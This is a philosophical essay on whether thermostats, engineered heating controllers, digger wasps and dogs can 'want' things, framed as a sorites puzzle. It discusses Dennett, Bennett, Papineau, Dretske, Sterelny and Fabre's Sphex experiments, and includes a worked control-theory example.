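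### Counting the thermostat in

Immediately after denying that there is a magic moment, Dennett says that the simple thermostat already has a minimally demanding representation of the world. If the first member of the series already represents something, there is no step from no representation to some, and the ordinary sorites for "represents" loses its first premise. Dennett includes the thermostat because he thinks this gives a better classification, not because he has reasoned step by step down from the dog. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) writes that we call the "poor dumb thermostat" an intentional system for the same reason that we call zero a number.

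McCarthy, who gave the thermostat three beliefs and one goal, defended the ascription partly as a "provocation" to people who thought such talk was sloppy. His serious reason was that the same simple pattern of beliefs fits all thermostats, even though they measure and record temperature in different ways. He suggested treating a goal as a belief of the form "It would be good if...", and thought criteria for belief should stay rather vague so they could cover a family of cases.

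In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft for a magazine, McCarthy (1983) also uses a comparison with numbers, but he compares the thermostat to one and a stone to zero. Although zero is a number, a basket with zero apples has no apples. One could therefore accept Dennett's comparison, put the thermostat on the same scale as the dog, and still say that it has no desires. McCarthy's comparison gives the thermostat a little of whatever the scale measures. He disliked the yes-or-no question of whether a machine has a mind, because a demanding definition would exclude every machine of the time and end the inquiry. His notes for the article (McCarthy, 1983) describe a plan much like Dennett's, to elaborate a thermostat until it became hard to describe what was known about it without mental terms.

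The philosopher John Searle thought all this was absurd. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his account of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. Searle calls the claim that thermostats have beliefs his favourite exaggeration on behalf of computers, and says he admires McCarthy's courage in extending it to almost any machine that can solve problems. Searle offers little argument here, but he does express the ordinary verdict on thermostats, on which the first premise of the sorites argument rests.

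It is easy to talk as if simple devices wanted things. Ooblick's *This Article Is About Self-Reference and Complexity (but This Title Isn’t)* discusses an example from Douglas Hofstadter's *I Am a Strange Loop*, a toilet tank in which the incoming water lifts a float that closes the inlet valve. We can say that the toilet "wants" to be full, and Hofstadter asks why such language appeals to us more for a system with feedback than for a less structured one. Ooblick offers counterexamples in both directions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the feedback builds to a howl, nobody says that the equipment wants anything. But people do say that water seeks its own level.

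The howl is a poor counterexample to a link with feedback control, because its loop amplifies the sound instead of correcting an error. The water is a better one, because it settles at the same level from many starting points, like Bedau's marble in a bowl, without a controller. Ooblick suggests that we are quick to see agents everywhere because missing a predator is more dangerous than imagining one. That may well be why we talk about goals so readily, but if so, our readiness is poor evidence that a float valve has even a minimal desire.

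Dennett's stricter test is whether talk of beliefs and desires improves our predictions. Even this lets in some odd cases. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, which helped him see how to protect his water pump. Dennett accepts that such examples include metaphors and perhaps outright frauds. He doesn't try to separate the systems that really have beliefs and desires from those we merely treat as having them, because he thinks the task would either never end or end by fiat. So even if the thermostat clearly passes the test and the lectern clearly fails it, there is no clear boundary between them. One could add to the lectern a strip of metal that bends very slightly in the heat, and begin another sorites series.

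### Bennett's condition

Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's philosophy of mind but thought Dennett was too quick to attribute beliefs and wants to a thermostat. We can say that the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. But physical explanations are generally deeper and more precise, so we need a reason to prefer this one. Not knowing how the device works would be a reason, but Bennett wants a better one. His "unity condition" allows talk of wanting only when it brings together episodes of behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common.

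One of Bennett's examples is a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we learn nothing more by saying that the creature wants food. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. These situations have in common only that the animal can do something to get food, and its movements have in common only that they tend to get it, so we can't describe the pattern without mentioning food. Bennett then allows for mistakes, since an animal that catches flies may also snap at a piece of bark blown past by the wind. The situation only has to seem to the animal like one in which it can get food.

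A simple thermostat fails this test, because a single sentence about temperature and a switch covers everything it does. Bennett thinks this could explain why so many people feel it's just wrong to say a thermostat wants anything. The sea creature fails for the same reason, so he is not drawing a line between animals and artefacts.

McCarthy could reply that his pattern of beliefs unifies thermostats with quite different mechanisms. But the phrase "a controller with a set point" unifies them just as well without mentioning wanting. The reply also seems to me to miss Bennett's condition, which concerns the varied behaviour of one system rather than the varied construction of many.

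Dennett's improved thermostat looks much more likely to pass Bennett's test. It can learn about the cold from a sensor, from shivering people or from being told, and it can respond by running the boiler, buying fuel or seeing to the weather stripping. These are alike in helping to keep the room warm. The additions that tied the thermostat's states to heat have also given its behaviour the kind of unity Bennett asks for, so he and Dennett might agree about the improved device while disagreeing about the original.

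But the condition isn't sharp. Suppose we make the sea creature respond to a second chemical, then to a passing shadow, and give it a second way of feeding. We can still list the triggers and the movements. With several hundred of each, the list is unmanageable and "it wants food" is far more informative, but no single addition makes the list unmanageable. Bennett admits in passing that his condition makes the justification a matter of degree. He adds that things can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale", as he thinks the thermostat does.

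This admission brings back the sorites argument that Dennett had avoided. If Bennett is right, the simple thermostat is a clear case of not wanting, as the first premise requires. The improved thermostat or the dog can serve as the clear case of wanting, and the condition that separates them from the simple thermostat comes in degrees. Bennett has a better reason than Dennett for the ordinary verdict on thermostats, but he has to face the question of where wanting begins.

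### The first mammal

Dennett has a favourite comparison for that question, an argument that comes from the philosopher David Sanford. The blogger Pollack gives the version in Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
2. If there have been any mammals, there have been only finitely many.
3. But if there has been even one mammal, its mother was a mammal, and so was her mother, and so on without end. That contradicts the second premise, so there have been no mammals.

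The first premise is a tolerance premise applied to family trees. The argument assumes only that the number of mammals is finite and that no animal is her own ancestor, so unlike the thermostat argument, it doesn't need a clear case at the far end, such as a fish. In ordinary logic, these assumptions imply that if there have been any mammals, at least one had a mother who wasn't a mammal. That mammal would be the "prime mammal" of the argument's name. The same reasoning applied to wanting implies that there was a first animal that wanted something, whose mother wanted nothing.

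Dennett says that mammals came gradually from ancestors that clearly weren't mammals, through "hard-to-classify intermediates", and that we go wrong by insisting that each animal in the line must be a mammal or not. Pollack agrees, and thinks that people who look for a sharp beginning to meaning in the history of life are making the same mistake. In Edge, the biologist Richard Dawkins blames a habit of mind that he traces to Plato. If you think of every rabbit as an imperfect copy of an ideal rabbit, it won't occur to you that rabbits might have evolved from something else.

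Dennett's diagnosis explains why nobody digs for the bones of the first mammal. It doesn't fully solve the argument, which relies only on its premises and the logical principle that each animal either is a mammal or isn't, with no appeal to ideal mammals. If that principle fails for the intermediates, we still have to say whether the first premise is false, neither true nor false, or very nearly true. These answers lead to different accounts of the argument, and Dennett's diagnosis doesn't settle which is right.

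Biologists can avoid the problem by defining a group as one ancestor together with all its descendants, as they often do. In an example from Inference, your mother and everyone descended from her form such a group, so your mother belongs to it and your grandmother doesn't, however alike they are. If we defined "mammal" in this way, starting from a particular female, the first premise would be false of her. No similar definition is available for wanting in Dennett's series, because a dog doesn't descend from a thermostat, and a machine that came to want things would presumably not have inherited the ability.

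### "Sorta", and whether Dennett needs a theory

In his later book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett uses the word "sorta" for partial cases. He says that there were sorta mammals before there were mammals, and that a fairly simple robot can sorta believe or sorta want something. Psybertron's *Hold Your Definition* describes "sorta" as an operator that allows approximate definition. With it, we can use a word that partly fits without claiming that it fits completely or is only a metaphor. Dennett had long been impatient with having to choose between those two claims. Philosophy Now's *I’ve Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett* quotes him asking where, on the "downward slope to insensate thinghood", real believing and desiring stop and the "as if" kind takes over.

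"Sorta" is useful for describing the improved thermostat, which has some of what we look for in a desire and lacks the rest. But the word gives no measure of how much the thermostat has, and unlike a theory of degrees of truth, it has no rules for combining partial cases in an argument. It also creates a middle region of systems that sorta want things, and we can ask which system is the first in it. The edge of that region seems no sharper than the line it replaced.

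Some of Dennett's later claims look less gradual. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, examines his advice not to attribute comprehension to an animal when mere competence would explain its behavior, and his conclusion that genuine comprehension is uniquely human. This conclusion seems to conflict with his view that even very simple systems "sorta" comprehend. The two can be reconciled if the difference between us and other animals is very large but evolved gradually. In 1981 Dennett had already said that we differ from thermostats in degree, but so greatly that we learn very little about a complex system by understanding a simple one.

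He does take a position on one issue that a theory of vagueness would have to settle. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory views, he says, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe or want. Bennett agrees that when no evidence settles which of two things an animal believes, we shouldn't suppose that one answer is right but unknowable. That goes against the spirit of epistemicism. As with Smith's coffee, though, both are discussing what a creature believes or wants, which is a separate question from whether it wants anything.

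A remark of Dennett's about vision suggests how he might extend the point. In one experiment, people looked at a bar that was red at the top and green at the bottom, with the middle falling in the eye's blind spot. They saw a complete bar but couldn't say where the colours met. Dennett suggests that the brain may simply conclude that the bar has two colours, without representing a boundary between them. There would then be no fact about where the represented boundary is, just as there is no fact about whether Shakespeare's Falstaff had a sister. Perhaps our use of "wants" similarly settles whether the word applies to thermostats and dogs without settling anything about the step between them. Dennett doesn't draw this comparison, and we would still have to explain how to reason with such a word.

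Dennett gives reasons for not going further. He complains that some philosophers divide every subject in two, make everyone choose a side, and then divide that side again. If we had to decide whether centres of gravity are real, and said that strictly speaking they aren't, we would have to conclude that a low centre of gravity can't help a sailboat stay upright. He also declines to give a general theory of what exists until the specialists agree about smiles, holes and haircuts.

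That is a fair reason to postpone metaphysics, but the sorites argument still needs an answer, because its ordinary sentences about thermostats, dogs and small changes can't all be true. Dennett's best reply is to reject the sentence about thermostats. This works only for a very thin sense of "wants", and the puzzle returns when we ask where wanting begins between the lectern and the thermostat, or which systems want things as a dog does. On the whole, his approach works well for describing intermediate machines without a theory of vagueness, but it doesn't show that there is no sharp line. An epistemicist can agree that there is no magic moment, since on that view the step where wanting begins looks just like the steps on either side of it.

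## A heating controller changed in thousands of small steps

Dennett's improved thermostat can't support a strict sorites argument, because anyone who wants a sharp line can draw it where the thermostat gains an eye or an ear. A strict version needs a machine that changes in steps too small to seem important, yet ends up as something that clearly wants things. A heating controller can start such a series, and the first two thousand steps are simple enough to calculate.

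### Papineau's ladder

*The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), a paper by the British philosopher David Papineau, opens with him deciding where to get a haircut. The barber down the road would want to talk about philosophy and the tube to Camden Town would be crowded, but it was a nice day, so he decided to walk to Camden Town. Few animals, if any, plan like this, and Papineau arranges the simpler ways of controlling behaviour in levels of increasing complexity.

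A creature on the lowest rung does one thing all the time. A creature on the second acts only in certain conditions, as a shellfish might close whenever a shadow passes. On the third, the creature must also have a need, so it feeds only when food is present and it is hungry. On the fourth, it has several needs and acts on whichever is dominant. On the top rung, learning shapes all of these responses, and the creature comes to do what has brought it rewards in similar conditions.

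In *Human Minds*, Papineau describes the intermediate steps more exactly. Suppose a fish tends to do B in condition C when a certain drive is active, because its ancestors got food by doing B in C. He takes the drive to represent the outcome, food, and the tendency to represent that doing B in C will produce it. If he is right, something rather like a small desire appears as soon as needs do, along with something like a belief about how to satisfy it.

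But a ladder of five rungs has only four steps, and each step adds a whole new component. In the simulation study *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, for example, agents without motivations eat grass if they see it, try to mate if they see a neighbour, and rest if they see nothing. The study treats the addition of motivations as the emergence of a new level of control. Someone who thinks wanting begins there has no reason to accept the tolerance premise for that step, because the step is large.

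According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), evolution started with coarse mechanisms for telling good conditions from bad ones and added to them step by step, with the later mechanisms typically working at a more abstract and longer-term level. This makes a gradual history plausible, but each addition could still have been a sizeable new part, and the sorites argument only works if a part can be introduced gradually.

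### A dial for each part

One way is to install every part at the start with its influence set to zero, and then turn the influence up. Each part gets a dial with 1,000 equal steps:

- Feedback gain sets how much heat the controller supplies for each degree of present error.
- Memory sets how much heat it adds for the running total of past errors.
- Prediction sets how far it relies on a forecast of the room's temperature an hour ahead instead of the present reading.
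- The learning rate sets how far it can revise its own gain each night in the light of how the day went, from nothing up to 10 per cent.
- Choice among set points sets how much a second target counts, such as the humidity of the air.

The last dial gradually introduces Papineau's dominant need. Suppose the machine can run either its heater or its humidifier. It multiplies the humidity shortfall by the dial's setting, compares the result with the temperature shortfall, and works on whichever is larger. At a setting of 0.001, if the air is 10 percentage points too dry, the machine runs the humidifier only while the temperature is within a hundredth of a degree of its target. At a setting of 1, a shortfall of one percentage point in humidity counts as much as a shortfall of one degree in temperature.

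These five dials give 5,000 steps, and the final machine is still only a very good heating system. More dials have to add the rest of an animal's motivational organisation, including hunger, thirst, fear and learning to find new things rewarding, as well as a body for it to control. Nobody knows enough to write out that part of the series, but the argument depends on its being possible. There is some reason to think it is if an animal's wants depend on how strongly the parts of its nervous system affect one another, because those strengths could in principle start at zero too.

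The dials have to weaken the processes, not just their effect on movement, because a paralysed person can still want a drink. If the first system contained a complete doglike mechanism disconnected from its muscles, it wouldn't be a clear case of wanting nothing.

The series starts with the system that has every dial at zero and ends with one that has an animal's full motivational organisation. The tolerance premise here is that turning one dial up by a thousandth of its range never makes the difference between wanting nothing and wanting something.

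"Small" now has a definite meaning, and it is safer than before to say that the first controller wants nothing. McCarthy could ascribe to an ordinary thermostat the goal that the room should be OK, but a controller with every dial at zero never does anything, whatever the temperature.

### Two dials in numbers

Imagine a badly insulated room that would sit at 0 °C without heating. The set point is 20 °C, T is the temperature of the room, and the error e is 20 − T. With time in hours, the temperature changes at this rate:

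dT/dt = −T + k·e + m·∫e dt

The first term is the heat lost to the outside. The second is the heat the controller supplies in response to the present error, where k is the gain. The third is the heat it supplies in response to the running total of error since startup, where m is the strength of the memory. We assume that the sensor is exact and the heater can supply any amount of heat.

With no memory (m = 0), the temperature stops changing when the heat supplied equals the heat lost, so T = k(20 − T). Rearranging gives the temperature at which the room settles:

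T = 20k / (1 + k)

Suppose the gain dial runs from 0 to 9 in a thousand equal steps of 0.009. The first step warms the room from 0 °C to about 0.18 °C, and the last brings it to 18 °C. Each step warms the room less than the one before, so the room is already at about 10 °C after 111 steps, and the last step adds less than 0.002 °C. Someone in the room would probably not feel the difference made by any single step.

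A higher gain brings the room closer to 20 °C, but no gain gets it all the way there, because the controller supplies no heat when the error is zero. With a gain of 9, the room settles at 18 °C, where the error is 2 degrees and the controller supplies 9 × 2 = 18 units of heat, which balances the loss.

Memory can remove it, because the running total keeps growing for as long as the room is too cold. Leave the gain at 9 and let the memory dial run from 0 to 1, so that each step adds 0.001. The equation for the error becomes

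e″ + 10e′ + m·e = 0

where the dashes stand for rates of change. Any m above zero eventually takes the error to nothing. When m is small, the remaining error shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size every 10/m hours, a period that engineers call the time constant. At the first setting, m = 0.001, the time constant is about 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months.

| Gain k | Memory m | Final temperature | How the room gets there |
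|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 °C | It never warms |
| 0.009 | 0 | 0.18 °C | In a few hours |
| 9 | 0 | 18 °C | In about half an hour |
| 9 | 0.001 | 20 °C | From 18 °C, it takes about 290 days to reach 19 °C |
| 9 | 1 | 20 °C | From 18 °C, it takes about a day to reach 19.8 °C |

If the room is at 18 °C when we turn the memory to its first setting, the temperature rises by about 0.005 °C in one day. A thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree would take three weeks to show any change.

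### The first setting above zero

The strongest objection to the argument rests on that first step of the memory dial. The step hardly affects the room for weeks, but it raises the temperature the room eventually reaches from 18 °C to 20 °C. The other 999 steps change only how quickly the room gets there.

The difference also holds in milder weather. If the air outside warms from 0 °C to 5 °C, a room whose controller has no memory settles at 18.5 °C instead of 18 °C. If the controller has any memory at all, the room still settles at 20 °C. With memory, the final temperature no longer depends on the weather or the gain, only on the set point. It seems fair to call this a difference in kind, and it brings the controller closer to having 20 °C as its goal, in any sense of "goal".

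A step can be both tiny and decisive because its effect depends on how long we wait. Over any fixed period, even a century, we can make the effect of the memory as small as we like by choosing a small enough m. But if we fix m and wait long enough, the effect is always 2 degrees, however small m is. The tolerance premise looks plausible when we think about what the machine does over a day, and much less so when we think about where it would finally settle.

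The first setting above zero on each dial could mark a similar change. A machine that never learns becomes one that learns a little, and a machine with one target becomes one with two. A philosopher could therefore accept the tolerance premise for nearly all of the steps and reject it for one of these. Anyone with the circuit diagram could find this sharp line, unlike the epistemicist's line, which nobody can find. Few people would put the line at the memory dial, but some philosophers have held that learning, or a certain kind of goal representation, is what matters.

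### Learning from consequences

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning from consequences separated creatures that act for reasons from devices that merely respond. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature, but it closes the switch because an engineer wired it that way. In an animal that learns, an inner state can come to control a movement because of what the state indicates and because the movement turned out well. A follower of Dretske might say that wanting begins at the first setting above zero on the learning dial.

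At that setting, the controller can revise its gain by at most 0.01 per cent a night. With the memory off, a year of maximum nightly increases would take the gain from 9 to about 9.3 and warm the room by less than a tenth of a degree. Dretske cared about learning because it could explain why an inner state causes what it does. After that year, the engineer's original setting still explains almost all of the controller's behaviour. If a system can want things only if learning explains its behaviour, then learning presumably has to explain a reasonable amount of that behaviour, and "a reasonable amount" has no obvious sharp boundary.

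It is also unclear which dial introduces learning. We can rewrite the controller with the memory so that its output is k·e + b, where b is a background level of heat that starts at zero and rises whenever the room is too cold:

db/dt = m·e

The machine is the same, but m now looks like a learning rate, and b looks like something the controller has learned about how much heat the room needs. One could reply that real learning changes a system's rule, not just a number the rule uses. That distinction is hard to apply to the rewritten equation, because an engineer can describe b as part of the rule or as a number the rule uses.

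Biologists have similar trouble classifying how animals learn. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separates classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, from instrumental learning, in which it repeats actions that have had good results. A nematode worm with 302 neurons has shown the first but not clearly the second. It also learns to avoid the taste of food that made it sick, which might be either kind. In one species of anemone, individuals become less bold after losing a fight, and Godfrey-Smith asks whether they have learned that fighting is a bad idea for them. Some specialists doubt that the distinction is usable in most experiments, since an animal that repeats a rewarded action may only have learned that the experience of performing it predicts food.

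The engineer can still tell whether the learning dial is at zero, even if nobody is sure how to classify the worm. But if the criterion is also meant to separate wanting from not wanting in animals, it has to rely on a notion of learning that already has borderline cases.

Papineau raises a further difficulty by comparing learned and innate behaviour. An animal may respond to a situation in a certain way to get food because that response worked for its ancestors, or because it worked earlier in its own life. He says that the causes differ but the resulting structure is the same. A newborn animal that looks for milk by instinct could then have a drive organised just like a learned one, yet a strict learning criterion would deny that it wants the milk. Dretske's followers can accept this, since they think the history matters, but many people would more readily believe that the newborn wants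 milk than that the criterion is right.

### Goals apart from particular responses

In the Australian philosopher Kim Sterelny's account, the simplest creatures have detection systems, which trigger a set response to a single cue. A cockroach, for example, runs when hairs on its body detect a gust of air, which is often the sign of an approaching predator. Spurrett explains in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* how Sterelny gets from detection systems to something like belief. An animal might track one feature of the world through several cues and also have several responses to it. Its inner state then represents the feature without being tied to any one response, and Sterelny calls such a representation decoupled.

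He also distinguishes drives, which help regulate the body's internal state, from preferences, which represent changes the animal aims for in the outside world. If wanting requires preferences, it might begin at the step where the machine first represents a goal separately from the particular movements that serve it. A controller whose low reading only switches on a heater would not qualify, but one that could also close a window or wake the owner might.

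Sterelny measures decoupling by how many different responses a state can lead to, so decoupling comes in degrees. A vervet monkey that recognises an eagle, for example, may hide, prepare to fight or become more alert. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, points out that we could describe this as three more specific perceptions (eagle far away, eagle at middle distance, eagle about to strike), each with one response. He prefers to call a state decoupled if the behaviour it leads to depends on the animal's motives. The sight of a fruit tree, for instance, may lead an animal to sit in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

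Papineau hopes that this will pick out decoupled states absolutely, however finely we describe them. It seems to me to work no better against the dials, because a motive can make a difference of any size. Suppose an animal goes to the tree to eat on every occasion, whatever its motives, and is then changed so that on one hot day in a thousand it goes to sit in the shade. Its perception of the tree now guides two kinds of behaviour, but it would be strange to say that the animal wanted nothing before the change and wants something now.

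Papineau says the distinction between drives and preferences isn't sharp either. Sterelny says that preferences can concern the outside world, free an animal from immediate rewarding sensations, and let it learn new wants and rank its motives. Papineau replies that even a wish to reread *Middlemarch* won't move you unless the idea makes you feel good. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliott, who had lost the ability to react emotionally to what he imagined and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without making it.

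Papineau's example of a drive with a target in the outside world is the male sex drive, which aims at impregnating a female and not just at lowering a hormone. He allows that in temperature regulation the target and the internal balance may coincide. This concession is unnecessary for a heating controller, because its target is the temperature of a room and not of the controller. Judged only by whether its target is in the outside world, the controller looks more like a creature with preferences than a thirsty rat does, which suggests that having such a target can't be enough for having preferences.

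New wants can also develop gradually. If an animal always passes a landmark on the way to food, it comes to value passing the landmark for its own sake, and will learn other behaviour to get there. If the landmark no longer leads to food, it gradually loses its value. It would be hard to say on which trip the animal first wanted to see the landmark, or on which it stopped wanting to.

### An influence too weak to notice

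A defender of the tolerance premise can object that, if the line is at a first setting above zero, whether a machine wants anything could depend on an influence too weak for anyone to notice. Two controllers might keep their rooms within a hundredth of a degree of each other for a day, yet only one of them would have a desire.

The reply is exaggerated for the dials I described. A controller with the memory at 0.001 gets within a tenth of a degree of 20 °C in about three and a half years, and heating systems often last longer than that. But the defender can use finer steps. With a million steps on the memory dial, the first setting is m = 0.000001 and the time constant is more than a thousand years. The final temperature still changes, but no owner would ever benefit from it.

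A difference too small to notice can still be real, and whether a word applies can depend on it. Someone who owes a penny is in debt, even if they never find out. But gaining a penny doesn't make anyone rich, because being rich takes enough money, not just some. The objection succeeds only if "wants" works like "in debt", so that any amount of learning or any second response would be enough for the controller to want something.

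This seems unlikely on theories that tie desire to action. We say that a dog wants food because this helps explain what it does, and an influence that changes nothing in a machine's working life explains almost nothing. Bennett's condition also requires that talk of wanting bring together varied behaviour, and a vanishingly weak second response adds almost no variety. A reward-based theorist can disagree more easily, since that theory allows desires in a creature that can't move, but would still need to explain why the faintest trace of reward-based learning should count as fully as a dog's.

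Differences in kind also occur where nobody would want to draw the line. Suppose the memory dial continued past 1. Up to and including m = 25, the room temperature rises slowly from 18 °C to 20 °C without going beyond it. Above 25, the temperature overshoots and swings back, although at first the overshoot is far too small to measure. This change is as exact as the one at zero, but I can't think of any theory on which a controller would begin to want a warm room at m = 25. So exactness can't be the reason to draw the line at zero.

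Dretske's and Sterelny's reasons for caring about their features support the claim that a creature with plenty of learning, or with goals that guide many kinds of action, is very different from a thermostat. They give much less support to drawing a line at the first thousandth. Still, the objection shows that the tolerance premise isn't equally safe at every step. A theorist who is willing to say that any amount counts can reject the premise without contradicting any calculation about the room.

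### Turning the dials in another order

The series turned up the gain before the memory, but it could have used another order. We can turn five dials from zero to full in 120 orders if we finish each one before starting the next, and in far more if we alternate between them. The order affects how small the steps are. If we turn up the memory first and leave the gain at zero, the first setting warms the room by nearly half a degree in a day, almost a hundred times as much as it did in the original order. At full memory and no gain, the room overshoots its target and reaches about 23 °C before it settles.

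Asking at which step wanting begins therefore makes sense only if we also say which order we followed. If there is a sharp line, it must be like a border on a map, which travellers cross after different distances depending on their route. This dependence on order neither supports nor refutes the tolerance premise, because a sorites argument needs only one order in which every step is small, and someone who believes in a sharp line can say that every route from the first system to the last must cross it somewhere.

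The order matters more if some parts can't do anything without others. A controller can't learn to choose better between two targets while only one of them has any influence. Godfrey-Smith asks when the evolution of minds has this structure, which he calls a tower, and when different abilities appear on different branches of a tree. In the survey of invertebrates he relies on, every animal known to learn from consequences can also learn by association. Bees and crabs can do both, while worms have been shown only to learn by association. He is cautious about this pattern because a failure to find an ability may only mean that nobody used the right test.

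*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a looser scheme, which sorts learning very roughly into four levels, from getting used to a harmless stimulus to culture that accumulates over generations. It calls the scheme a heuristic because no hierarchy of learning and cognition is universally accepted, and notes that insects already show abilities from the second and third levels.

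Dennett improved the information available to his thermostat before he gave it much to do. Spurrett argues that evolution could have followed the opposite order, with preferences coming before anything like beliefs. By preferences he means states that rank the available actions, so that drinking moves up the ranking when the animal is dehydrated. Either might be useful without the other, even though wanting a biscuit won't take you to the pantry unless you believe there are biscuits there. In the same way, someone patented a method of storing food in tins more than four decades before there was a general-purpose tin opener.

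His main example comes from computer science. Some learning programs improve their ranking of actions from rewards alone, without any model of what their actions will lead to. He warns that designers often give such programs a lot of help. A chess program, for example, may receive the exact position of every piece, so it needs no way to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. If he is right, a series that begins with preferences is at least as natural as Dennett's. Someone watching that series might say "it wants" long before "it believes", the reverse of the order they might use for Dennett's.

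### If the last system wants nothing

A critic can also grant every step and the conclusion that the machine at the end wants nothing. There is then no puzzle about where in the series wanting starts. This answer is easy to accept if the last system is a heating controller with extra parts, but harder the more that system resembles a dog.

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes several grounds for such a refusal. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a goal-directed process in nature follows an evolved program, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. An engineered controller has no evolved program, however well it corrects its errors. Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of a goal, and he thought such behaviour was common among mammals and birds. A critic could combine these views to argue that the dog wants things and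 the machine does not.

Another possibility is that we project goals onto the living world, and that talk of goals is a human bias or a useful fiction. Okasha notes that Mayr and Nagel both tested their accounts against cases they thought they could already classify, assuming that goal-directedness was an objective property that marked out a natural kind. He doubts that they were entitled to assume this, partly because biologists don't use "goal-directed" as a technical term. His doubts concern goals in a wide sense, including those of a developing tadpole, so they needn't extend to a dog's desire for food. If they do, the sorites argument loses its agreed case of wanting.

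Some critics might demand more than a dog can offer, such as reasoning about how to get what it wants. Papineau (2001) suggested in an early version of his work, *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before, whereas people can learn a new one by watching. He describes monkeys in Puerto Rico whose trainers burst coconuts in a fire. The monkeys ate the flesh but apparently didn't learn to put coconuts in the fire themselves. Camp and Shupe, in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, mention a more successful monkey, one of a troop of about a thousand, who carries coconuts to a concrete dock and breaks them with a special toss.

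In *Human Minds*, Papineau tries several versions of this contrast and finds that each one fails. Experimenters trained Japanese quail to get food by pecking at a treadle or stepping on it, and let other quail watch. The watchers copied the action only if they had seen it produce food, so they seem to have learned from observation that it worked. In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes use the quail to argue that the division between conditioned responses and rational behaviour is unclear and distracts from asking which animals have which abilities. A critic who reserves wanting for rational creatures would have to explain which side of that division the quail are on.

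Ending the series with a living dog answers critics who insist that a machine can't want. But they can then place the start of wanting anywhere among the steps that replace circuits with tissue, such as where the system first becomes alive or conscious. All 5,000 steps of the heating controller would then fall on one side of the line. The line still wouldn't be sharp unless life or consciousness begins at a single step, and having a cell take over one small task from a circuit seems no more decisive than moving a dial a thousandth of a turn.

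## The digger wasp and the idea of a hidden line

The yellow-winged Sphex, a wasp that hunts crickets, falls somewhere between a heating controller and a dog. She digs a burrow and stocks it with paralysed crickets for her young to eat. When she brings a cricket home, she leaves it with its antennae touching the entrance, goes in alone, reappears a few seconds later and drags it in by the antennae. It seems natural to say she wants to get the cricket inside. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published an experiment that makes this much less natural to say. Philosophers still cite it as evidence that the wasp is a mere mechanism, though most of them seem to know only half of his results.

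### What the wasps did

Fabre, in *The Hunting Wasps*, describes moving the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was underground. She came up, fetched it back to the entrance and went down again alone. He moved it again, and she did the same. He repeated this forty times with one wasp and stopped only when his patience ran out. Other wasps in the colony were just as persistent, as were those he found there the following year.

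Then Fabre tried a colony some distance away. After two or three repetitions, a wasp there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a third place, the trick worked every time. He concluded that there were clever and stupid tribes of Sphex, and that the young inherited the difference.

The version philosophers know leaves out the clever tribe. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge's likely source described the forty repetitions and then, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that eventually dragged her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the American wasp and also Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. Dennett quoted this version several times from 1973 onwards, and Hofstadter coined the word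 "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is only mechanical.

Other naturalists had meanwhile repeated the test on several species. Keijzer's survey shows how much their results varied:

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One American Sphex | She repeated the visit four times on each of two days and seven times on another, then took the prey in |
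| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions before a wasp took the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American Sphex wasps | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 took the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The visit is often useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn around inside the burrow, so they can't skip the visit without learning to turn somewhere else. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position helped keep it from getting stuck in the tunnel.

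Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to us partly because the experimenter has complete control over the wasp. He cites a study in which moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. If he is right, some of our confidence that Fabre's wasp wanted nothing comes from Fabre's control over it and not from anything about the wasp itself.

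### Forty-one imagined wasps

Imagine a row of wasps numbered from 0 to 40. Wasp 0 drags the cricket in the first time someone moves it. Wasp 1 repeats the visit once before dragging the cricket in, wasp 2 repeats it twice, and so on up to wasp 40. The row doesn't include a wasp that never adapts, because the difference between adapting eventually and never adapting might be one of kind, like the step from zero to the first setting above it on the controller's memory dial.

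The number of repetitions alone is a poor guide to wanting. People who press a lift button twenty times usually want the lift. Baerends's wasps could repeat the visit twenty times, yet each looked after several nests at once. He changed the number of caterpillars in artificial plaster nests and showed that a wasp assesses the supply in a single inspection, then adjusts how much food she brings for the rest of the day.

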